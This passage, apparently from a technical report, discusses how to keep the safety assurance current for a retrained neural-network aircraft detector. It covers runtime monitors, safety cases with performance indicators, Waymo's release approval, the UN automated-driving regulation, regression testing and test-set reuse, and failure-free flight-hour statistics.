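The guarantee covers only the situations in the original table. Between those situations, the software uses the nearest entry, and at long range the entries for turn advice are 8,000 feet apart. The simplified tables for turn advice also assume that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. By the study's estimate, the full system would have about 22,000 times as many situations per network for turn advice as the simplified one, and 32 times as many for climb and descent. The safety net also reproduces any bad advice in the original table.

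Nobody could build such a table for the camera, because it would have to list every possible image with the aircraft in it. The study also assumes that all aircraft broadcast their positions. If an aircraft does not broadcast and the camera misses it, the collision avoidance software would have no data on it, however reliable that software is.

### When a new model affects the monitor

Some monitors depend on the model they check, so a new release can stop a monitor working properly even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. Suppose the monitor switches the detector off when the confidence of its tracks stays below 60% for two seconds. The partner chose 60% because the old model was usually wrong below it. If the retrained model gives 55% confidence to detections that are mostly correct, the monitor will keep switching the detector off unnecessarily. If it gives 80% confidence to mistakes,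 the monitor will leave the detector on.

The work for a new release therefore varies with the type of check.

| Check | Work after retraining with the same ODD and sensors |
|---|---|
| Limits on time, height and brightness | Confirm that they still apply |
| Unfamiliar images, compared directly with the training data | Update with the new training images and retest the threshold |
| Unfamiliar images, judged by the network's internal response | Build again for the new network and retest |
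| Agreement with a second sensor | Retest the allowed differences in position and timing |
| Consistency and physical limits | Retest detection and false alarms |
| Safety net | Run the new network on the whole table and replace the corrections |

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the specification between learned and conventional parts as a versioned document that changes with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. For the detector, the specification could define what a confidence of 60% means and how long a track may take to appear. The partner could then test each release against the specification before checking the monitor.

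A new model can make a monitor a nuisance by triggering it more often, even if the monitor does not depend on the model. The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 treats repeated use of the fallback in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. Operators can also send the monitor's alarms to the supplier as field data.

### Does perception have an independent check?

The main objection to the third view is that a perception monitor often has no independent reference to check the model's output against. The F-16 system has terrain data, and the safety net has a table of correct answers. A monitor that could reliably find every aircraft the camera missed would itself be a traffic detector, and engineers need the neural network because they can't build such a detector with simple conventional software.

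AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, lists as an open question whether simplex monitors can work for every use of machine learning, and under what conditions they cannot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report released in June 2026, assessed runtime assurance among other methods. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring and new standards specific to AI, and finds that certification needs significant advances before safety-critical systems can rely on machine learning.

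Supporters can reply that a monitor does not have to catch every kind of failure. Checking a reported target is easier than searching the whole sky, as the narrow radar beam shows. A company can use monitors to detect false targets, failed cameras and flights outside the ODD, and rely on learning assurance and tests for missed aircraft. This division is sensible, but the company can no longer promise that a new model leaves the safety argument unchanged.

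A partner could instead add a second detector, perhaps an infrared camera with a separately trained model. If each detector misses 2% of aircraft and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.04% of aircraft. But if half of each detector's misses are the same small, distant aircraft, both miss about 1%, 25 times as many. The partner would have to measure how often the two fail together, and do so again whenever either model changes.

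The partner could also limit the detector to airspace where every aircraft must carry a transponder. That would mostly close the gap, but the camera would then add little.

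## Keeping a safety case current with evidence from operations

A partner that allows its detector to be used only where every aircraft must carry a transponder relies on other people's equipment. If more of those transponders are broken or switched off than the partner expected, the detector becomes less safe even though its software hasn't changed. The fourth view is that the company should write down such assumptions in a document called the safety case, together with its reasons for believing the product is safe, and keep checking them for as long as the product is in service. The company revises the safety case at every release and whenever data from operations contradict it.

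### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector misses no more than 2% of aircraft at the required range". Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim directly. An argument is the reasoning by which several smaller claims together establish a larger one, up to the top claim that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. Assumptions are statements that the argument depends on but the company has not proved.

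A safety case needs an argument that connects its test reports to its claims. A report may show that the model missed 1.6% of aircraft in the test images, but the safety claim is about real flights. To apply the result to real flights, the company has to argue that the test images resemble what the fleet encounters, that the labels are correct, and that the installed version behaves like the trained one. A reviewer can then check each step for defeaters, the term safety engineers use for reasons to doubt it.

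In the running example, suppose the current release misses 5% of aircraft over snow-covered ground and 1.2% elsewhere. If a tenth of encounters are over snow, it misses about 1.6% overall. The overall miss rate would reach 2% if the snowy share rose to about 21%, so the partner's safety case includes the assumption that the share stays at or below 20%.

The supplier now retrains the model on more images of snow. Some of the evidence becomes stale, meaning that it describes something that has since changed. This is a small part of the partner's safety case:

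| Claim or assumption | Support | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model misses no more than 2% of aircraft | Test report | Stale, because the report is about another model |
| The installed version's boxes stay within 2 pixels of the trained model's | Comparison on the aircraft's computer | Stale |
| The tracker confirms an aircraft within two seconds | Tests of the tracker with the network | Stale, because confidence values may have changed |
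| No more than 20% of encounters are over snow | Flight records | The records are still valid, but the limit needs recalculating |
| The detector gives no output below 300 feet | Integration test | Valid, because this part of the software is the same |
| The pilot keeps looking outside | Cockpit trial | Valid for now, but pilots may look out less as the detector improves |

A claim with stale evidence may still be true, but the partner cannot rely on it until someone repeats the test. So far, a good change impact analysis would produce much the same list. The safety case adds more on the assumptions. If the retrained model misses 3% of aircraft over snow and 1.3% elsewhere, its overall miss rate stays within 2% until about 41% of encounters are over snow. The partner can relax the limit on encounters over snow to 40% and let operators fly more in the mountains.

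An assumption can also fail between releases. If operators had moved aircraft to mountain bases before the retrained model was ready, and the snowy share had risen to 30%, the old release would have missed 2.3% of aircraft. The claim would have been false, but an authority would have had no design change to review.

### Indicators that can refute a claim

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to detect when evidence from operations contradicts the safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and the company attaches it to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument that depends on it fails, even if nobody has been hurt.

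With an indicator, the company decides in advance which value would prove its claim wrong. Ordinary performance monitoring is less definite, so people can argue about whether a drop in detection from 98.6% to 98.3% matters.

Once that happens, the company can correct the product, restrict its use or find another valid safety argument. If the snowy share is 30%, the partner could stop flights from some mountain bases until it receives the retrained model. Raising the threshold to 35% instead would still leave the detector missing too many aircraft.

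Companies can also attach indicators to claims about their own work. If the safety case includes a claim that the supplier analyses every reported miss within 30 days, the number of reports overdue for analysis is an indicator. Such early signs are important because hazardous failures should be too rare to serve as a warning.

Some claims are hard to measure. The aircraft doesn't record where the pilot is looking, so the partner has only indirect signs that pilots still keep a lookout. The partner could count how often pilots report aircraft that the detector missed. If pilots report fewer misses while a comparison with transponder data shows that the number of misses is steady, they may be looking out less.

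### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published its method for approving new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria, each forming a branch of the company's safety case. In September 2026, when its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously, Waymo (2026) still referred readers to a paper for its acceptance criteria.

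Some of the criteria concern how the car drives, for example in situations that could cause severe injuries. Others concern whether the company has finished its safety work. One requires engineers to assess each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Another requires any individual risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it to be escalated and given a deadline for resolution. A criterion on field safety requires continuous monitoring, with the option of suspending part or all of the service.

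The evidence comes from tests of the proposed release and from the service record of earlier releases whose behaviour is still relevant. Three groups of people then take part in the decision:

- Each method of evaluation has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and writes a report on the release.
- A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
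- A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it.

The board also decides how the release enters service. It can leave a new condition such as denser fog out of the ODD, introduce the release gradually, limit the total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities according to how well the company knows each one. A partner in the running example could similarly install a release on only 20 aircraft for the first month. Together they would fly about 830 hours, enough to reveal a frequent fault such as constant false alerts.

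Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, as a manufacturer with an FDA change plan does, but missing a target does not necessarily block the release. The safety board weighs all twelve criteria together, and none has formal priority, although Favaro and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a deployment. Weighing the criteria together lets the board consider evidence that the targets don't cover, but the board could also excuse poor results in one area because of good results in another.

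Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a system is ready. US carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves each software release in advance. Waymo's board can therefore decide on its own to deploy a release, whereas a partner in aviation would still need approval under Part 21.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

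International rules for cars will soon require a safety case for approval. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted requirements for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the product's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). Such a system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check that its measures work.

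According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a driverless vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

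Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules don't reduce this to a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting from service than on strict pass/fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how each authority judges a safety case. The guidance meant to make those judgements consistent was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has said that its regulation builds on the draft UN text but adds more detailed provisions.

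In early December 2026 the rules were not yet in force. The forum adopted them under two treaties. Under the first, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The new regulation under this treaty, provisionally No. 185, takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object by late January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July. The second treaty includes the United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to the first. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), had asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future American rules.

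Monitoring after sale may take longer to work in practice. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded CERTAIN project is developing a system for this assessment.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine learning components in road vehicles. It includes guidance on building an assurance argument for such a component and keeping it safe after deployment. Under this guidance, the manufacturer monitors the component in operation for changes in its environment or performance, and reassesses safety before issuing a retrained version.

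### Updating the safety case automatically

With four releases a year and three partners, engineers would have to revise twelve safety cases annually. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed having software do part of this work, in what they called a dynamic safety case. The software would use monitoring data to update the confidence in each claim, and alert engineers when the argument no longer held.

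The simplest part is linking every test report to a release number. When the number changes, software marks the report as stale, reruns the test, and blocks the release if the test fails. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes tools that turn legal and safety requirements into rules a computer can check in this way.

A review of 44 studies of such mechanisms, in safety-critical and other fields, found that few connect monitoring in service with the evidence a company shows to auditors. Many of the studies describe only a design or a prototype. In defence, where software may need to change within days, *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of demonstrating incremental certification in 2027 to 2029.

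Judging an argument is harder than rerunning a test. Software can check whether the detector still passes its tests on images of snow, but a person has to decide whether those images resemble the snow at a newly opened base. Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence as an open research problem.

### Estimating failures by situation

A single miss rate for the whole ODD can hide a serious weakness in one part of it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that estimates a model's reliability separately in each situation and updates the estimates as data arrive.

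To use the method, engineers first divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain at night", by combining conditions like weather and time of day. They then estimate how often each situation occurs and collect a record of successes and failures from tests or service. A company can collect this record safely by running a model in shadow mode, which means recording its outputs without using them.

For a situation with r successes and f failures, the calculation in its default form is

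estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + f + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + f + 2)

With no data, the method assumes a success rate of 50% and sets the uncertainty to 1, its highest value. Each observation reduces the uncertainty. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The method weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall figure.

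Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged on the true rates. They then tested a neural network that detects people and vehicles in road images, using 10,000 labelled images. The results for people include these:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
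| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% does not show the failures in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the results from the separate situations, they also got 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because this calculation accounts for how little data some situations have.

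They class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where performance looks adequate but more data is needed, and suggest either restricting use in those conditions or collecting more data. Their figures support restriction more strongly than this suggests. If the 22 observations are independent, the true success rate is probably between 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. However, several of the people may have appeared in the same image, in which case the observations would provide less evidence.

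The record of failures would be the hardest input to obtain for the traffic detector, because its log leaves out the aircraft it missed. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no data. A distant, half-hidden aircraft counts as much as a close one, and situations that nobody thought of don't appear in the results.

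The method never discounts old observations, which is a further problem when releases are frequent. If the supplier kept one running total across releases, years of good results from earlier versions could hide a regression in a new one. The supplier would have to start a new count for each release or decide how much of the old count still applies.

### Why a safety case suits frequent releases

The other three views all depend on assumptions about how people will use the product. An authority that approves a release assumes that the test images represent real flights. A change plan sets pass criteria for expected operating conditions, and a monitor needs a fallback that works where the aircraft flies. Supporters of the fourth view can argue that only a safety case brings these assumptions together and makes someone responsible for checking that they still hold.

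A safety case can also include everything the other approaches provide, so a company would not have to choose one approach for the whole product. Tests under a change plan support some claims, a runtime monitor supports others, and DO-178C covers the conventional software.

### Can a developer argue its way to approval?

Companies write safety cases to show that their products are safe, so they start from the conclusion and look for evidence to support it. A skilled author can make weak evidence look convincing, especially when a release deadline is close.

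In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

One reply is to separate the people who write the safety case from those whose work it judges. At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluation methods lead the writing. The owners of the methods check that the text describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. According to EVMagz, the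 audit found that the programme complied with an industry best practice and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance.

These measures help against unintentional bias, but the internal reviewers are all Waymo employees, and the audit examined the process rather than the safety of each release. The objection is therefore strong against companies that approve their own products. It is weaker where an authority makes the decision, as under the UN regulation or Part 21, if the authority has enough experts to challenge the argument. Providing enough experts could be difficult when one supplier's partners alone submit twelve revised safety cases a year.

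### Who chooses the indicators?

A company that chooses its own indicators can pick measurements it expects to do well on and set thresholds it is unlikely to cross. It may also leave out what is hard to measure. For the detector, false alerts are much easier to count than missed aircraft, so indicators based on the log could look excellent while the detector missed more and more gliders.

*A Blueprint for AV Safety* (Waymo, 2023) says that a developer should make sure its acceptance criteria are appropriate and sufficient. Waymo's targets also go through a separate approval before anyone evaluates the release, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. However, outsiders cannot check how demanding the targets are. For one criterion, Favaro and colleagues print "X%" in place of the required percentage.

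Events can also show that a company chose poor indicators, because people outside the company may notice problems that its own measurements miss. Waymo, for example, had to recall its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. But for a traffic detector, such an event could be a collision.

An authority could reduce the problem by agreeing on the indicators and thresholds with the company before the first release and allowing changes to them only with its consent. It could also demand the raw measurements and add an indicator the company does not control. For the detector, this might be the number of near misses reported by pilots of other aircraft.

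## Whether tests before release can show that a retrained model is no worse

Near-miss reports can expose a bad release only after it has flown. An authority that approves each release, or approves a change plan in advance, relies on tests with recorded encounters to find the problem earlier. Because retraining can affect any output, these tests have to cover all of the model's behavior, and precise results require a great deal of data.

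### Change impact analysis without dependencies

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires engineers to determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities they must repeat, as *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) explains. Engineers do this for code by tracing dependencies. If a programmer changes how long the tracker fills a gap, engineers can search the source code to find every function that reads the setting or uses the result. The change can affect the rest of the code only through shared resources such as memory or processor time.

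A retrained network has nothing similar to follow. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls this problem "Change Anything Change Everything" and attributes it to the lack of a design specification inside the model.

Change impact analysis still works for everything around the model. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety case for perception in automated driving whose structure depends on the task, not the particular model. After retraining, engineers recheck the performance bounds against the same test sets and leave the other claims unchanged. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find evidence that a change has invalidated. With either method, the supplier learns which tests to repeat, but not which aircraft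 the new model will miss. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends more testing to compensate for the missing traceability.

### Fifty corrected misses and forty new ones

Suppose the supplier runs the old and new releases on the same 10,000 test encounters. The old release misses 100 aircraft. The new one detects 50 of those but misses 40 that the old release detected.

| | New release detects | New release misses |
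|---|---|---|
| Old release detects | 9,860 | 40 |
| Old release misses | 50 | 50 |

Total misses fall from 100 to 90, a 10% improvement, but 40 of the 90 are cases that the old detector caught. These are called regressions or negative flips, and a report that gives only totals would leave them out. A pilot who has learned where the old detector is weak would not know to expect them.

Even the improvement is uncertain. McNemar's test, the usual method for comparing two models on the same cases, ignores the 9,910 encounters on which the releases agree. It checks whether chance could explain the split among the other 90:

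χ² = (50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) ≈ 1.1

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the two releases were equally good, corrected and new misses would still split at least as unevenly as 50 to 40 about a third of the time. The supplier would need about 55 corrected misses against 35 new ones to call the new release better.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the new release is no worse, though, because a test on a tiny dataset would rarely detect a difference even if there were one. The useful result is the range of differences that fit the data, which at 95% confidence runs from about 29 fewer misses per 10,000 encounters to about 9 more. The supplier can therefore claim that the new release is at most 0.1 percentage points worse, but not at most 0.05. Any claim that a release is "no worse" needs such a margin, and someone has to set it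 in advance.

The 40 regressions could also all be gliders. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that an update can look limited on average while completely changing the model's behaviour in one subgroup of cases. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for robots, recommends that companies not deploy an update just because its average benchmark score has improved.

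Some regressions have nothing to do with the new data. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were regressions, replacing one model with the other would have turned about 5% of all results from right to wrong, with no gain in overall accuracy. A supplier could measure this effect by retraining the old release on its old data. If that alone produced 35 new misses, the added training images would explain few of the 40.

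A supplier could focus its tests if it knew which cases an update was likely to break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They found that how difficult a case was for the old model only partly explains whether the new one fails it. On one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but measures of how much the update had changed the model's output more often added predictive information for harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. Vision models may behave differently,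 but these results give a supplier little reason to test only the cases that look risky.

### How many encounters a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of test cases needed to check an error rate:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

To keep the probability that the measured miss rate is more than one percentage point below the true rate to at most 0.001, the supplier needs 34,539 independent encounters. If each aircraft in the running example met one other aircraft per flight hour, the whole fleet would take longer than one release period to record that many encounters.

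Pai applies a slightly stricter version of the formula to the no-entry sign detector and gets 26,393 independent samples, with a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points.

One percentage point is also a coarse tolerance for a detector that may miss only 2% of aircraft. Halving it to 0.5 points quadruples the required number of encounters to 138,156. The formula is pessimistic because it holds for any error rate, and calculations that use the low miss rate need fewer encounters.

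Counting images instead of encounters does little to solve the problem, because consecutive images of one aircraft are far from independent. A detector that processes six images a second collects 34,539 of them in about an hour and a half. Suppose an encounter lasts 20 seconds and produces 120 images, and the errors within it have a correlation of 0.8. By the usual correction for clustered data, those 120 images are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. The 34,539 images then come from 288 encounters and are equivalent to about 360 independent images, which gives a tolerance of nearly ten percentage points instead of one. Pai assumes that images are independent when deriving requirements for the sign detector, but points out that engineers can't assume this when they verify that the detector meets them.

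Showing that a release is no worse in a rare condition takes a large sample of that condition. In the sample change plan, the supplier withheld a release because it missed 4.8% of dark aircraft over forest, against 4.0% for the first approved release. If the test set held 1,000 such encounters, that was 48 misses against 40, a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose that in 3% of these encounters, one release detects the aircraft and the other misses it. The supplier would then need about 7,400 such encounters to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that an equally good release is no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than the old one.

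*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes that the supplier name the subgroups beforehand, limit the probability of releasing a model that is worse than a set tolerance on any of them, and keep the old model if the new one doesn't pass. Since a release has to pass on every subgroup, adding subgroups doesn't make a bad release more likely to pass, but it does make a good one less likely to. If a release that is as good as the old model has an 80% chance of passing on each of four subgroups, and the results are independent, it has only a 41% chance of passing on all four. The supplier can raise that figure only by collecting more data or accepting a wider tolerance.

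### Labelling only the disagreements

Comparing two releases takes far fewer labels than encounters, because only the encounters on which they disagree need labels. If both releases report an aircraft, or neither does, the encounter adds nothing to the difference in their performance, whether or not an aircraft was there. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a release test on this fact and extends the test's guarantee to a whole sequence of updates.

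Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues had already used this idea in 2019 in a system that automatically tests each new version of a model, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. They calculated that, if two versions differ on at most 10% of cases, people need to label only 2,188 cases per version to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability.

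Two releases of a good detector would disagree much less often. If unlabelled recordings show that they disagree on no more than 1% of encounters, the same method needs about 7,700 encounters to measure the difference to within 0.5 points at δ = 0.001. Staff would have to label only the encounters on which the releases disagree, about 77 of them.

Labelling only the cases where the two releases disagree makes quarterly comparisons practical, but it doesn't replace the test against the 2% requirement. If both releases miss every glider, they agree on those cases, so nobody labels them and the misses go undetected.

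### What happens when a test set is used again

Few suppliers could collect tens of thousands of new encounters for every candidate model, so most will want to reuse a test set. Reuse is risky because the test results influence development. If a version fails over forest, the developers add forest images to the training data and test again. By the third attempt, they may have a model that performs better on the forest encounters in that set but no better than before over other forests. This can happen even if the developers never see a test image.

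Renggli and colleagues calculate how much larger the test set must be to allow for this. If the developers never learn the results, judging H models requires replacing δ with δ/H. If they learn after each test whether the model passed, it requires δ/2^H, because there are 2^H possible histories of passes and failures, each of which could lead to a different next model, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The table again uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

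| Models judged | Same set, results withheld | Same set, pass or fail reported | New set each time, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41,471 | 48,402 | 165,884 |
| 12 | 46,964 | 76,128 | 563,568 |
| 36 | 52,457 | 159,306 | 1,888,452 |

A supplier that releases four times a year makes 12 releases in three years. Rejected candidates count too, so if it tries three versions for each release, it judges 36 models in that time. Reusing a test set is still much cheaper than building a new one each time, provided that the supplier plans for reuse from the start.

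The third column assumes that developers learn only whether each test was passed. In the sample change plan, the separate test team also gives them the overall results. A score such as 98.37% contains much more information than a pass or fail, so the calculation no longer applies. The team should report only whether the version passed.

Another remedy is to retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then every result the developers receive is "fail", so there is only one possible sequence of results to allow for, and the set can be as small as if they had received no results. If the supplier permits four attempts per release, each set needs 41,471 encounters. The developers can use the retired set for training. The supplier can still compare releases tested on different sets by running the frozen old releases on the new encounters.

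Test sets often fail for simpler reasons, such as overlap with the training data. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at a carmaker about this problem. All six who worked directly on data or models had encountered it, some in academic or personal projects. Those who had encountered it in industry said they caught it well before production. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random. Another had found that the training and test sets both contained recordings of the same place, driven in opposite directions. A verification engineer blamed constant re-splitting, which leaves no valid test set. The engineers recommended splitting by time and location, checking new images for similarity with old ones, and keeping a fixed evaluation set from places that don't appear in the training data.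 Interviews with ten people at one company can't show how common such mistakes are, but a supplier that adds field data every quarter has many chances to make them.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Suppliers can also try to cause fewer regressions. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation method penalises the new model during training for departing from the old one's output, with extra weight on images the old one got right. In a test of retraining the same design on the same data, the method cut regressions from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed close to 30%. If the detector's regressions fell by the same proportion, its 40 new misses would drop to about 15. Averaging the outputs of many models reduced regressions further, to 1.70%, but needed 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which would be a heavy computing load for an aircraft.

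*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) covers the supplier's usual case of retraining a model on the old data plus some new data. It proposes using parameter values between those of the old and the retrained model. This keeps more of the old behaviour but can lose some of the improvement, so the supplier has to check that enough of the improvement remains.

More recent methods reduce regressions without eliminating them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn new categories, as a traffic detector might if a customer wanted it to recognise drones. New categories reduce the margin between the old ones, so a small shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. During training, the method gives the new categories an artificial advantage, which forces the model to separate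 the old ones more clearly. On ImageNet, regressions fell from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost the same overall error rate, and a variant that reached 6.02% made more errors overall. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured how much predictions of chemical properties change when a model is retrained on a different sample of the data. Its best method reduced the change by 39–42% but doubled the training computation.

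Most of these experiments used photographs with one label each, and none used an aircraft detector. They also measured regressions only on unaltered images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model may still classify an image correctly but have become more prone to error when the image is changed slightly. A count of regressions on unaltered images would miss that.

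A mathematical guarantee is possible in principle. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines an update method as safe if a chosen property of the model still holds after any update, whatever the new data. The definition does not cover how well the model learns from the new data, so even a method that never changes the model satisfies it. A supplier therefore has to show separately that an update with such a guarantee was worth making.

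### Frequent releases and safety work

Self-driving car engineers have faced the same conflict between speed and analysis for longer than aviation engineers. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) reviewed companies' published safety reports and research on frequent releases of safety-related driving software. Safety depends on how components interact, so even a software-only change requires an analysis of the whole system, including hardware. Many in the field doubt that a company can do this thoroughly in short cycles, which is one reason safety engineers have been wary of frequent releases.

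One study in the review found that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, which fits within a quarterly release cycle. But if one team did this for three partners in turn, four such releases would take up to 24 weeks of the year. According to the review, new features or a wider ODD are likely to take longer than a bug fix.

Companies express more confidence in their own tests. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, tests each week's software against the current stable version and adopts it if safety has improved significantly. AutoX, a robotaxi developer, said that simulation and other test tools let it update its software within two days. Neither the weekly cycle nor the two-day update includes approval by an outside authority. Weekly comparisons add up to 52 tests a year, so if a company runs them all on one fixed set of scenarios, that set will quickly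 lose its statistical value.

Nouri and colleagues find that automation helps most with repetitive work, such as tracing which documents a change affects and rerunning tests. A person still has to decide whether 40 new misses have something in common.

### What each view can conclude

An authority that examines each release can conclude that the release is at most a stated margin worse than the previous one, overall and in each condition with enough test encounters, but it can't conclude from an impact analysis that everything else is unchanged. Its reviewers can examine the 40 new misses one by one and still reuse the test set, as long as they don't pass the details on to the developers.

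A predetermined change plan can support the same conclusion about margins if it adds three terms to those in the sample plan: the number of independent encounters for each condition, the number of candidates that may be tested on one test set before the supplier retires it, and what the developers learn from each test. Without those terms, a supplier could follow the plan and still release a worse model by testing candidates until one passed. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) suggests also setting a budget for the expected number of harmful updates over a whole series. If each release has a 5% chance of being worse than the tests indicate, 12 releases will include 0.6 bad ones on average. The paper counts an update as harmful only if it lowers average performance, so the plan would need a separate budget for rare conditions.

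A runtime monitor lets a partner accept a wider margin for false targets, but not for missed aircraft.

In a safety case, the company can use the test to support the claim that the retrained model is at most 0.1 percentage points worse, at 95% confidence, for the mix of conditions in the test set. It can list regressions in untested conditions as an open risk to be checked in service. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* asks developers to assess the danger of not updating as well as the danger of the update. In this example the two are nearly the same size, because the fleet would go on missing 50 aircraft without the update and would miss 40 new ones with it.

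## How far hours flown with one release count for the next

A safety case that lists untested conditions as open risks relies on flight experience to resolve them. In the running example, the fleet flies each release for only 25,000 hours before the next one replaces it. That can support only weak claims if the count restarts at zero with each release. Carrying over earlier hours can support stronger claims, but someone has to justify combining the records of models that may each miss different aircraft.

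### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose a detector has a constant rate of λ hazardous failures per flight hour. The probability that it flies T hours without one is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If the failure rate λ is 3/T, the probability of T hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make such a record even less likely, so engineers call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

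| Failure-free flying | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, one release | 8,300 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole fleet, one release | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole fleet, one year | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole fleet, three years | 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ |

The fleet needs three years of flying to support the target of 10⁻⁵, and by then it has flown twelve releases. The hours flown with one release alone support only a bound twelve times the target.

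Even with three years of flying, a detector that exactly met the target would probably not pass, because it would average three hazardous failures in 300,000 hours. A detector would need a true rate of 10⁻⁶ hazardous failures per hour to have a 74% chance of having none in that time. A single failure raises the required flying time to about 474,000 hours. However, a release four times worse than the target still has a 37% chance of flying its 25,000 hours without a hazardous failure.

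### The limits that two papers described in 1993

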